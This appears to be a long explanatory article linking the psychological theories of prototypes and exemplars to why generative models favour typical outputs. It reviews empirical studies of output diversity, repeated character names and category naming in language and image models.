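# Why generative models return the most typical instance, and what that means for diversity and copying

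## What are prototypes and exemplars, and how do they apply to generative models?

A generative model learns a probability distribution over texts or images and produces outputs by sampling from it. Language models, which write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are generative models of text. Many image generators use diffusion models, which work differently but also learn a distribution. Both kinds tend to return the best-known or most typical member of a category. For instance, when asked for a metaphor about time, most current language models compare it to a river.

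People also lean towards typical cases, and psychologists have two main accounts of how they represent categories. In prototype accounts, a person stores a summary of the category, called a prototype, while in exemplar accounts they store the particular members they have met so far, called exemplars. Psychologists developed both to explain how people sort dot patterns and rate how typical different fruits are. The accounts also apply to generative models because each is equivalent to a standard statistical method for estimating a probability distribution, and a generative model is such an estimate.

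### How generative models learn and produce

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Training lowers the average of −log p over the true next tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies, so a perfect base model would produce typical answers only as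 often as they appear in the data. If 30 percent of writers compared time to a river and 1 percent to a thief, it would produce the river 30 percent of the time and the thief 1 percent. Any further concentration on typical answers has to come from imperfect learning, the way the software samples, or later training.

To produce text, the software draws a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. Most systems have a temperature setting, T, that alters the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution by moving probability towards tokens that were already likely. Near zero, almost all the probability is on the most likely token.

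A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on demonstrations of good answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on a reward for each output. In preference tuning, human or AI judges compare outputs and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, usually with a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Pretraining rewards a model for matching a whole distribution, but in preference tuning the model can satisfy a judge by giving the same good answer every time.

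To build a diffusion model, developers add random noise to training images, in amounts from slight to total, and train a network to estimate that noise. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until a picture remains. A text prompt guides the estimates.

A generative model's outputs can lack variety or originality in several ways. Memorization is the storage of all or part of a particular training example in a model's weights. When the stored material reappears in an output, verbatim or nearly so, that is regurgitation, which researchers have to show by comparing outputs with training data. Mode collapse is the concentration of outputs on one or a few modes, the peaks of the distribution, although many good outputs exist. Researchers can show it by comparing outputs with other acceptable answers, without needing the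 training data. Output diversity measures how much repeated outputs differ from one another in wording or meaning. A reported loss of diversity is hard to interpret without a stated measure and baseline, such as human writing or the same model before post-training.

These can occur separately. A model that recited a different stored poem at every request would regurgitate with high diversity, while one that always gave the same new poem would show mode collapse without copying anything. A model could also give hundreds of different answers, none of them dominant, and still vary less than a group of people does. Researchers use the similar term "model collapse" for a different problem, the loss of rare content when developers train models on the outputs of earlier models.

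### Prototypes

In the classic 1968 experiment on prototypes, the psychologists Posner and Keele taught people to sort dot patterns that were distortions of a few originals, then tested them on the originals, which they had never seen. According to the study's abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, people classified the originals more easily than other new patterns from the same category. People who trained on more varied patterns were also better at classifying badly distorted new ones. Posner and Keele concluded that people abstract information about the original from the instances they have stored, but left open whether this happens during learning or only when the original first appears. In the second case, people could classify the original without having stored a prototype.

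*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) summarized the following decade of similar experiments. People classified prototypes they had never seen about as fast and as accurately as the patterns they had trained on. After several days, they had forgotten more about the training patterns than about the prototype. The usual interpretation, which the paper disputed, was that people have one kind of memory for the summary and another for individual items, and that the second fades sooner.

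Everyday categories have a centre as well. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) took 20 members from each of six categories, including furniture, fruit and weapons. Other people had already rated how well each member fitted their idea of the category. Chair and sofa were rated the most typical furniture, and telephone the least. Four hundred students then listed the attributes of items, with a minute and a half for each item. An attribute scored one point for every member of the category that had it, and an item's "family resemblance" was the total score of its attributes. The rank correlation between family resemblance and rated typicality ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Four categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and two had none. But the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared 2.

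Rosch and Mervis offered this as a description of how categories are structured and explicitly not as a model of mental processing, though readers have sometimes treated it as one. Their measure adds up the features an item shares with each other member of its category, so it fits a mind that stores individual members at least as well as one that stores a summary.

### Exemplars

Medin and Schaffer proposed that people judge a new item only by the stored items it calls to mind. In their context model, the similarity of two items is the product of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each dimension on which they differ. A yellow circle and a blue triangle, for example, have similarity c × f, where c is the similarity of their colours and f is the similarity of their forms. One large difference can therefore make the similarity low, however many features the items share. Medin and Schaffer give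 the example of a mannequin, which looks like a human being in many respects but which nobody mistakes for one.

The product rule also favours one close match over several moderate ones. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by the same factor s, an item that differs from one stored member on one dimension and from another on three has a total similarity of s + s³. An item that differs from both on two dimensions has a total of 2s². The first total is larger by s(1 − s)², which is positive for every s between 0 and 1. Averaging the stored members loses the information about how closely an item matches each one. In four experiments with geometric forms and drawn faces, the context model fitted people's choices better than models that add up evidence dimension by dimension, including the prototype models of the time.

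Robert Nosofsky extended this into the generalized context model, which places items as points in a psychological space. Similarity falls off with distance:

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y)^ω)

Here d is the distance between the items, with each dimension weighted by the attention people pay to it, and c sets how fast similarity falls as distance grows. Nearly all applications set ω to 1, which gives an exponential curve, or to 2, which gives a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve (Ashby and Rosedahl, 2017, *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*).

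Griffiths, Canini and colleagues (2007), in *Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process*, set the two theories side by side in one notation. Both give the probability of putting item x in category J as the similarity of x to J, times a bias towards J, divided by the total of the same product over all categories. They differ only in what counts as similarity to a category:

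prototype model: S(x, J) = s(x, p), where p is the prototype of J

exemplar model: S(x, J) = Σ s(x, xᵢ), summed over every stored member xᵢ of J

In prototype theory, a member of a category is typical if it lies near the category's summary, and the summary is the best example even if it has never occurred. An unusual member shifts the average slightly but is not stored separately. In exemplar theory, a member is typical if it has many close neighbours in its category. An unusual member is still a poor example, but it is stored individually, so people can still recognize it and classify it correctly.

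The exemplar formula can explain results that had seemed to require a prototype. An unseen original is similar to all of its distortions, so its summed similarity is high even though nobody stored it. Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, applied this explanation to older data. In an experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, people learned to sort descriptions of people into two clubs. Each description had three features, coded as digits, and a majority of 1s meant Club 1 while a majority of 2s meant Club 2. The pure case 111 never appeared in training, while 112 appeared often. Afterwards, people were most confident about which club 111 belonged to, but most confident of having seen 112 before. Other psychologists had taken this difference as proof that people store both instances and abstractions.

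Nosofsky's model uses only the stored instances and applies two rules to them. Recognition depends on an item's summed similarity to everything in memory. This sum is 14.9 for 112 and 5.5 for 111, because 112's own frequent presentations count towards it. Classification depends on similarity to one club relative to the other. Since 112 contains a 2, it also resembles the members of Club 2, so the model puts it in Club 1 with probability 0.78, compared with 0.87 for 111. With one adjustable parameter, the model's rankings correlated at 0.95 with people's classification ratings and at 0.94 with their recognition ratings. Nosofsky also addressed the concern that summing similarity over members amounts to using a prototype. If people had stored only the average, 111 should have felt the most familiar, but it did not.

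### Tests on real concepts, and the models in between

Artificial clubs are very different from natural concepts such as fruit and vehicles. In *Modeling Typicality*, Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2008) describe an earlier test in which they used both formulas to predict typicality ratings for 12 natural, everyday concepts, taking the prototype to be the average member. The exemplar model better predicted both the ratings averaged over people and the ratings of individuals.

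Their follow-up tested 11 categories, five of animals and six of artefacts. Exemplars again predicted typicality ratings better than the average did in nearly all of them, but a third model did better than both. It represented each category by a single point, placed wherever it best predicted the ratings. For most categories, this point was shifted from the average in the direction away from neighbouring categories, making it a caricature. All three models had the same number of adjustable parameters, so the third model's better fit was not due to having more of them. However, its point was fitted to the typicality ratings themselves, and the model does not explain how a person would arrive at it. The safest reading is that the average member represents a category poorly, but whether every other kind of summary does too remains an open question.

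Between storing every member as an exemplar and averaging them all into one prototype, a learner can group similar members and keep one prototype per group. Lee and Vanpaemel, in *Exemplars, Prototypes, Similarities and Rules in Category Representation*, show that a learner can represent a category of four members in 15 ways, from four separate exemplars to one average of all four. Voorspoels, Storms and Vanpaemel (2012) studied concepts formed by combining simpler ones and found that five to ten exemplars predicted typicality best, much as earlier work had found for simple concepts.

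The number of groups a learner should keep depends on the data. Griffiths and colleagues built a model that infers this number, with a built-in preference for fewer groups. They fitted it to an experiment by Smith and Minda in which 16 people learned two categories of six-letter nonsense words. Six of the seven words in each category matched the category's prototype in at least five letters. The seventh was an exception that looked like a member of the other category. People misclassified the exceptions at first and later learned them. A prototype model fitted the early part of training better, and an exemplar model fitted the later part better. Griffiths and colleagues' model reproduced this shift. It began with one group per category and, about 40% of the way through training, switched to two, one for the ordinary words and one for the exception. The same learner can therefore look like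 a prototype model or an exemplar model, depending on how much data it has seen.

### Categories as probability distributions

Ashby and Alfonso-Reese (1995), in *Categorization as probability density estimation*, supplied the link to statistics. Suppose that someone wants to know which category an item x belongs to. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(J | x) = P(x | J) · P(J) / Σ P(x | K) · P(K), summed over all categories K

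This has the same form as the choice rule of the two psychological models. The similarity of x to J corresponds to P(x | J), the probability density of x among members of J, and the bias corresponds to P(J), how common the category is. Learning a category then amounts to estimating P(x | J) from examples.

A prototype model does this parametrically. It assumes that the distribution has a known shape, such as a bell curve, and uses the examples only to find the parameters, especially the centre. An exemplar model makes a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bump, the kernel, on every example and adds up the bumps. The kernel method can follow a distribution of any shape, but Griffiths and colleagues point out that it needs more data.

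A category with members at 1, 2, 3 and 9 on a line illustrates the difference. Their average, 3.75, is not a member. The similarity between two points a distance d apart can be defined as the Gaussian exp(−d²/2w²), where w sets its width.

| Point | Similarity to the average (width 1) | Summed similarity to members (width 1) | Summed similarity to members (width 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.74 | 1.00 |
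| 2 | 0.22 | 2.21 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| 3.75 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the prototype model, 3 is the most typical member because the outlier at 9 pulls the average towards it. Under the exemplar model, 2 is the most typical because it has a neighbour on each side, and the average is no more typical than the outlier. Lee and Vanpaemel's 15 ways to represent four members include one that groups 1, 2 and 3 and leaves 9 on its own. Its two prototypes are at 2 and 9, where the width-1 curve peaks.

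We can generate new numbers by sampling from each estimate. A bell curve fitted to the four numbers has its centre at 3.75 and a standard deviation of about 3.1, so roughly 38 percent of its samples fall between 4 and 8, where the category has no members. To sample from the kernel estimate, we pick a stored member at random and add noise the size of the bump. At width 1, this yields new numbers near the old ones, and only about 9 percent fall in the gap. At width 0.2, each member has its own equal peak, and every sample is a copy of one of the four numbers with slight noise added.

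In this example, copying depends on the width of the bumps, which determines how closely a sample repeats a stored member, and collapse depends on the rule for drawing samples, which determines how varied they are. Fair sampling gives something close to 9 a quarter of the time at either width, but always taking the highest point of the width-1 curve gives 2 every time. Frequency also matters, because Nosofsky's version of the sum counts an exemplar once for each time it occurred. If 9 occurred three times in the data, its peak would rise to 3.0, above the peak at 2. Repetition alone would then make an item with no near neighbours the most likely output. In the same way, a very famous painting might become the most likely output for paintings in general.

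The analogy is limited because psychologists built these theories to explain how people classify things, not how they produce them. Classification is less demanding because Bayes' rule compares densities, so any error that affects all the categories equally cancels out. For example, a person can tell cats from dogs by their ears and be unable to draw either. In the experiment with the clubs, 111 was the easiest case to classify and 112 was one of the most familiar, but the results don't show which of them a person would name when asked for a member of Club 1. Psychologists study production in separate experiments.

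A neural network doesn't keep a list of its training examples to consult either. Exemplar theory may still describe its behavior, because a system can behave as if it summed over stored examples when it has only adjusted connections. Exemplar theory faced the same objection as an account of the brain. Ashby and Rosedahl point out that many more studies have found normal category learning in people with amnesia than have found it impaired, which is hard to explain if people classify by looking up memories of particular items. They revised the model so that learning changes the strength of connections between neurons instead of storing each item, and it made the same quantitative predictions as the original.

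Measuring distance is a harder problem. Everyone agrees how far 3 is from 9 on a number line, but two sonnets may be close in theme and far apart in wording. A generative model learns its own internal measure of similarity, which nobody chose and which researchers can only partly read, so nobody can simply look up the width of the bumps. The width may also vary within one model. Griffiths and colleagues let each category have its own number of clusters, and a model could similarly represent one famous photograph as a narrow bump and photographs of dogs in general as a broad one.

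## How much less varied is model output than human output?

Nobody can list every text a model might write, so researchers give it the same prompt many times and measure how much the answers differ. They use several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same set of answers.

### How researchers measure diversity

The most common method of measuring how similar answers are uses an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a long list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. They then average the cosines over all pairs of answers to get a similarity score. This method takes little compute and works on any text, but two answers to one prompt share a topic, a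 language and often a format, which raises the score even when the ideas differ.

Another method is to count distinct ideas, which requires a rule for when two answers are the same. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names counts as the same answer. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier, which agreed with the human labels on 79 percent of the other 100.

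A plain count gives an idea that came up once the same weight as one that came up forty times. The effective number of ideas takes the shares into account:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that express idea i. Four equally common ideas have an effective number of 4. If one idea has 85 percent of the answers and three others have 5 percent each, the effective number is 1.8. A related measure, the collision probability Σ pᵢ², is the chance that two answers drawn at random express the same idea. It is 25 percent in the first example and 73 percent in the second.

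A small sample misses rare ideas, so it makes a diverse source look less diverse than it is. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. They estimate how much of the population each sample covers, then shrink the samples with higher coverage until all are equal. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to language models in *What and Whose Knowledge?*

The choice of human baseline matters more than the choice of formula. A model that completes "as busy as a" with "bee" every time may be doing just what people do. The baseline should also be a group rather than one person, because a popular chatbot gives advice to millions. One person asked "What's the best car?" ten times will probably name the same car each time, but ten people won't all agree.

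### The Artificial Hivemind and its re-evaluation

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, reporting 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

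In the study's main example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They called the overall effect the Artificial Hivemind and warned that it could make human thought more uniform.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had Claude Fable 5 label the metaphors in the 750 answers about time. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. The next most common metaphors were a sculptor (18.4 percent), a pickpocket (16.4) and a weaver (13.6), followed by fire, money, trains, glaciers and others. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because 132 answers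 contained several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study. The river appeared in 90.2 percent of those, and weaving in 3.3 percent.

The two clusters were therefore largely an effect of the plot. In the newer data, two dimensions capture only 25 to 41 percent of the variation between answers. However, one dominant idea with a long tail is not obviously better than two clusters. The effective number of metaphors is 6.23 if every item on every menu counts, but only 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 percent of which used the river. Time was also an extreme choice of topic, since it produced less variety within individual models than any of the other eleven topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, travel and the internet.

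Their second criticism concerns the 0.8 threshold. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity of answers to different prompts, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two relevant answers to the same prompt will score higher than that, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the ideas were separated, and between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61.2 percent of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That share is two to three times as large, so the shared prompt explains much of the similarity but not all of it.

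The claim that different models converge also looks weaker when compared with two reference points. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about 8 different models on average. That number would be 1 if each model's answers were similar only to its own, and about 22 if similarity did not depend on which model wrote an answer. The models' answers therefore overlap, but the models are still some way from interchangeable.

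Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but dropped it because they suspected that most of the submissions were AI-generated. People have compared time to a river at least since Heraclitus, so without a human baseline we can't tell how much of the river's dominance is peculiar to models. The stricter baseline also consists of model answers, which may share a style that makes even different ideas look alike. Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper to describe the clusters as "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" and the comparison with random pairs as only a reference for the scale. The studies still show that models concentrate heavily on one idea for at least some prompts, and that their answers are more alike than the shared prompt alone would make them.

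### Comparisons with people

For NoveltyBench, eight of the researchers answered 100 prompts themselves. When asked to name a dappled-gray filly, they gave eight different names, including Oolong and Greg. Three of five sample answers from GPT-4o were "Silver Mist" or "Silvermist". The eight people also recommended eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times. Across the benchmark, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers in ten attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76.

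The eight people gave more varied answers than most of the leading models. Zhang and colleagues treat the variety in those answers as a lower bound on human diversity, because all eight people worked or studied at one institution. But eight people is a small sample, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Variety alone is also a poor goal. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74 distinct answers in ten, but it scored below GPT-4o on a measure that also counts quality.

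*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) has a much larger human baseline of 644 people, who wrote metaphors for four experiences, such as the most boring class they had taken or the messiest room they had lived in. To keep out AI-written answers, the survey software ended a session if the participant switched browser tabs twice, though this would not catch someone using a phone. Dong and Yakura then wrote a persona for each participant, with details such as age, first language, education and politics, and had three models answer as each persona.

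Every simulated group was less varied than every human group. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 percent of the diversity of people writing without AI. Higher temperatures raised diversity, but it levelled off short of the human range. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 exceeded that plateau, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish. A shortfall of a quarter is large, but far from the near-total sameness the river example suggests. The personas may have increased diversity by giving the models a different starting point for each answer.

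*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tests also resemble one another more than people's do. The difference remained after they controlled for how the answers were structured, so shared formatting can't fully explain it.

The result can depend on what researchers count. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares human and AI answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. Each AI answer typically covered more themes (a median of four, against one for human answers), but the AI answers were more alike (an average similarity of 0.535, against 0.347). Answers that all cover the same list of points will be more alike than answers that each make a single point. The AI answers were also more than twice as long, which may account for some of the difference.

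Model output is sometimes as varied as human output, or more so. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used the most even spread of words when completing sentences, but one high-temperature setting of Gemini 2.5 spread its words more evenly than they did in word association. People were only average on a measure of how far a few repeated words dominate the answers. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated emotions on a six-point scale while playing people from different countries. They usually used the scale less evenly than people did, but two model families matched or exceeded human diversity for friendly feelings when playing Mexicans and Chileans. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with one another and at only 0.47 with people's.

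### Comparison with web search

Wright and colleagues gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. They used a language model to break the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and computed the effective number of claims per topic. As a baseline, they did the same with up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic, because a search engine is a natural alternative to a chatbot for factual questions.

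The search results had an average effective number of 3,110, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model, so search was at least 18.7 percent more diverse. The true gap is probably larger, because the web pages covered less of the available claims than the models' samples did, and the correction for coverage can only shrink samples. But the Google results are from January 2026 and may include AI-written text, so they are not a purely human baseline.

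The gap has been shrinking for facts about well-documented topics. In every model family except Qwen, newer versions tended to make more varied claims than older ones, with especially large gains for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. This trend may not carry over to creative writing. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 among each model's metaphors, about what Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models.

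### Character names in fiction

Names are a useful measure of variety because they are easy to count and writers can choose them freely. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories, using five versions of the request "Write a story". At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent, and the name Elias in 26.5 percent. Elias appeared about 900 times as often per million words as in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. Rates in amateur stories from Reddit were similar to those in the novels.

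This baseline is imperfect because the novelists weren't simply told to write a story. A short story may also repeat its hero's name more often per word than a novel with a large cast. A fairer comparison would change the figure of 900, but it seems unlikely to close so large a gap.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested 20 models in four languages with a more demanding prompt, which required each story to include five pictured objects in order. With no attempt to increase variety, a model's most common name still went to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. The chance that two characters from the same model shared a name was 7.3 percent, about what it would be if the model drew from 14 equally common names.

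Parents also favour some names, but much less strongly. In French, Leo was the most common name both in the stories and in the civil registry, but it accounted for 16.6 percent of characters and only 0.7 percent of births. In English, Spanish and German, the five most common names in the stories and the five most common in the registry had no overlap, so the models are not simply choosing popular names. The models also differ in which name they favour. Gemma 3 27B favoured Tiber in its English stories, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite favoured Elias in all four languages.

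A narrower request can remove the variety altogether. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name a software developer 100 times and answered "Marcus Chen" every time. It also traces the spread of the name Elara Voss, which has no known use before language models and now appears in at least 62 books on Amazon.

### Writing with a model's help

Many writers use a model for only part of the work, which dilutes its influence on the finished text. In an early experiment by Padmakumar and He, people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike across authors and less varied in wording and content, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026). Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a model. Judges rated these writers' stories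 as more creative, but the stories also resembled one another more, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026).

In Dong and Yakura's experiment, one group of writers saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing each of their own. Another group thought of the metaphor themselves and used GPT-4o only to help explain it. The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the centre of its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

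| Writers | No AI | AI suggests ideas | AI helps with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

If we define diversity as one minus similarity, AI ideas reduced diversity by about 6 percent among the native speakers and about 9 percent among the non-native speakers. Replacing the writers with the best model lowered it by about 25 percent. Help with the explanation didn't significantly change the variety of the metaphors, but it made the explanations more alike. When Dong and Yakura measured metaphor and explanation together, both kinds of help reduced diversity by similar amounts.

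Each writer can still gain from suggestions that make the group's work less varied. A separate panel of 351 people, who did not know which metaphors had involved AI, rated metaphors as more apt and clearer when their writers had seen suggestions. Native speakers who had seen suggestions also scored higher for novelty and surprise. The suggestions came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer model might suggest a wider or narrower range of ideas.

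In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) added one person to a writing process otherwise run by AI. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Independent judges rated stories produced entirely by AI as more creative than stories produced entirely by people, but the AI stories were less varied. Having a person write the plan or make the revisions increased variety much more than having a person write the draft or the reviews. Human revision also lowered the creativity ratings, while human planning did not.

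The variety from human plans lasted through all the later AI stages. Li and colleagues found that people tended to remove or transform what they received, while the AI tended to keep and elaborate on it, which may be why unusual plans survived.

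## Is the favoured answer the most frequent, the average or the ideal one?

A model that keeps comparing time to a river is giving a typical metaphor, but "typical" has at least three meanings. The typical member of a category can be the one that occurs most often, the one closest to the average, or the one that best fits what the category is for. Chickens are the most numerous birds, but a robin is closer to the average bird because it is small, flies and sings. The ideal food to eat on a diet has zero calories, which hardly any real food does.

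If models favour the most frequent answer, the cause is probably how often it appears in their training data. But frequency alone couldn't explain a tendency towards the ideal answer, and training on human preferences might then be part of the cause.

### What people find typical and what they produce

Barsalou (1985), in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, compared how frequency, closeness to the average and closeness to an ideal affect typicality. In ordinary categories, a member's typicality depended mainly on how close it was to the average. Closeness to the average had no influence in categories formed around a goal, such as clothes to wear in the snow, where the warmest clothes are the best members whether or not they are average. A second experiment showed that averages and ideals both cause differences in typicality, and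 that the influences on a single category can change with context.

How often people had met something as a member of the category mattered, but its overall familiarity made no difference. Most people see chairs more often than logs, but they have seen logs used as firewood far more often than chairs. For a language model, the equivalent is how often an answer appears in response to similar requests in the training data, which is much harder to count than how often a word occurs.

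Psychologists can ask people to rate how typical an item is, or to name members of a category and see what comes to mind. In 1969, Battig and Montague gave American participants 30 seconds to list members of each of 56 categories. *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) describes how psychologists have since collected such "category norms" in several languages. The norms measure an item's typicality by the share of participants who name it. People tend to name the members that others rate as typical, and to name them early.

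People also start from typical members of a category when they try to invent something new. In 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked students to imagine and draw animals from another planet. Most of the animals had eyes, legs and left-right symmetry, and students who were told that the animal had feathers tended to add wings and a beak. Alan Jern and Charles Kemp later proposed that people generate new members of a category by sampling from a probability distribution they have learned for it, much as a generative model does. People and models therefore share a tendency towards the typical. But sampling from the learned distribution can't by itself explain why a model gives one answer nearly every time.

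### Naming members of a category

*Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026) asked 11 language models to name members of 297 geographic categories and found that prototypical places recurred across models, categories and temperature settings. It explains the lack of variety with Rosch's prototype theory, but a famous place is not a prototype in the sense of an average. The average bridge is a short, plain road crossing that few people have heard of. The Golden Gate Bridge is a canonical exemplar, a single well-known member that stands for the whole category. Models most likely name it because people so often write about it as a bridge.

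Image generators also return to the same landmarks. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) asked OpenAI's models for an image of Vienna, 30 times per model, and the models kept depicting the same or similar features. One picture showed St. Stephen's Cathedral in front of the Vienna State Opera. The two can't be seen together from that viewpoint, so the picture was probably not a copy of any one photograph. GPT-4o had named both buildings when it rewrote the request for the image model.

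Liu and colleagues also mention that most popular models name Canada when asked for a country. Canada is far from average in size, and English text probably mentions the United States more. If frequency explains this default, it must be how often people give Canada as an example of a country, which is the kind of frequency that mattered in Barsalou's study.

Models' answers match people's less closely for more specific categories. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025), 365 Italian speakers and eight open models listed types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, glasses and pasta. The study ranked the answers by availability, a score that is higher when many people name something and name it early. Only 24 percent of the top five answers from the best model, NeMo 12B, were also in the human top five. This figure overstates the disagreement,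 because the comparison counted only identical strings and two groups of Italians would not agree perfectly either.

For dogs, people's top five were the labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. NeMo's list had the beagle and Siberian husky in place of the dachshund and chihuahua. Five of the eight models put the bulldog in their top five, although it is rarer than the chihuahua or the Dalmatian in a large collection of Italian web text. This counts against word frequency in Italian as the explanation, but the models also learned from a great deal of English, where the order may be different.

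The models' probabilities partly match the human ranking. Pedrotti and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the most and least available members of each category in sentences such as "a labrador is a type of dog". When people's availability scores for the two members differed widely, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the more available one 70 percent of the time. When the scores were close, it did so 59 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent in both cases.

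Gupta and colleagues found that this knowledge varies with language. They had GPT-4o-mini rate the members of eight categories, such as fruits and sports, while playing a 35-year-old from each of five countries. The rank correlation between its ratings and each country's naming norms was 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese. The Portuguese norms came from children and the German ones from only 20 people, so the low figures may reflect the norms as much as the model.

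When prompted in German or Spanish, the model matched the American norms better (above 0.58) than the German or Spanish ones, so it may be applying much the same ranking, learned largely from English, in every language. However, the comparisons between languages used only the members that all five sets of norms shared, typically about ten per category, and these may be easier to rank. The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the results either, since French makes up an estimated 2.9 percent of the data and English 28 percent.

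### The drift towards an ideal value

It is hard to separate an average from an ideal in naming tasks, because nobody can compute the average of all bridges, for example. It is easier with quantities. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, each with a grade from A+ to D-. The hours came from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. The prompt then told the model to pick a sample number of hours. They ran three versions of this test, 100 times each, and separately asked the model for the average.

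| Hours with the best grades | Average reported by the model | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Low | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

The model reported the average correctly in every version, so poor arithmetic did not cause the drift. There was no significant drift with random grades or no grades. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap between what models describe and what they sample, and traces it to post-training.

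A simple pull towards good grades doesn't explain why the drift was much larger downwards (8.5 hours) than upwards (1.8 hours). The grades were also prominent in the prompt, and a model might reasonably treat them as a hint about which number to pick. However, Sivaprasad and colleagues found that explicit instructions to avoid the bias did not remove it.

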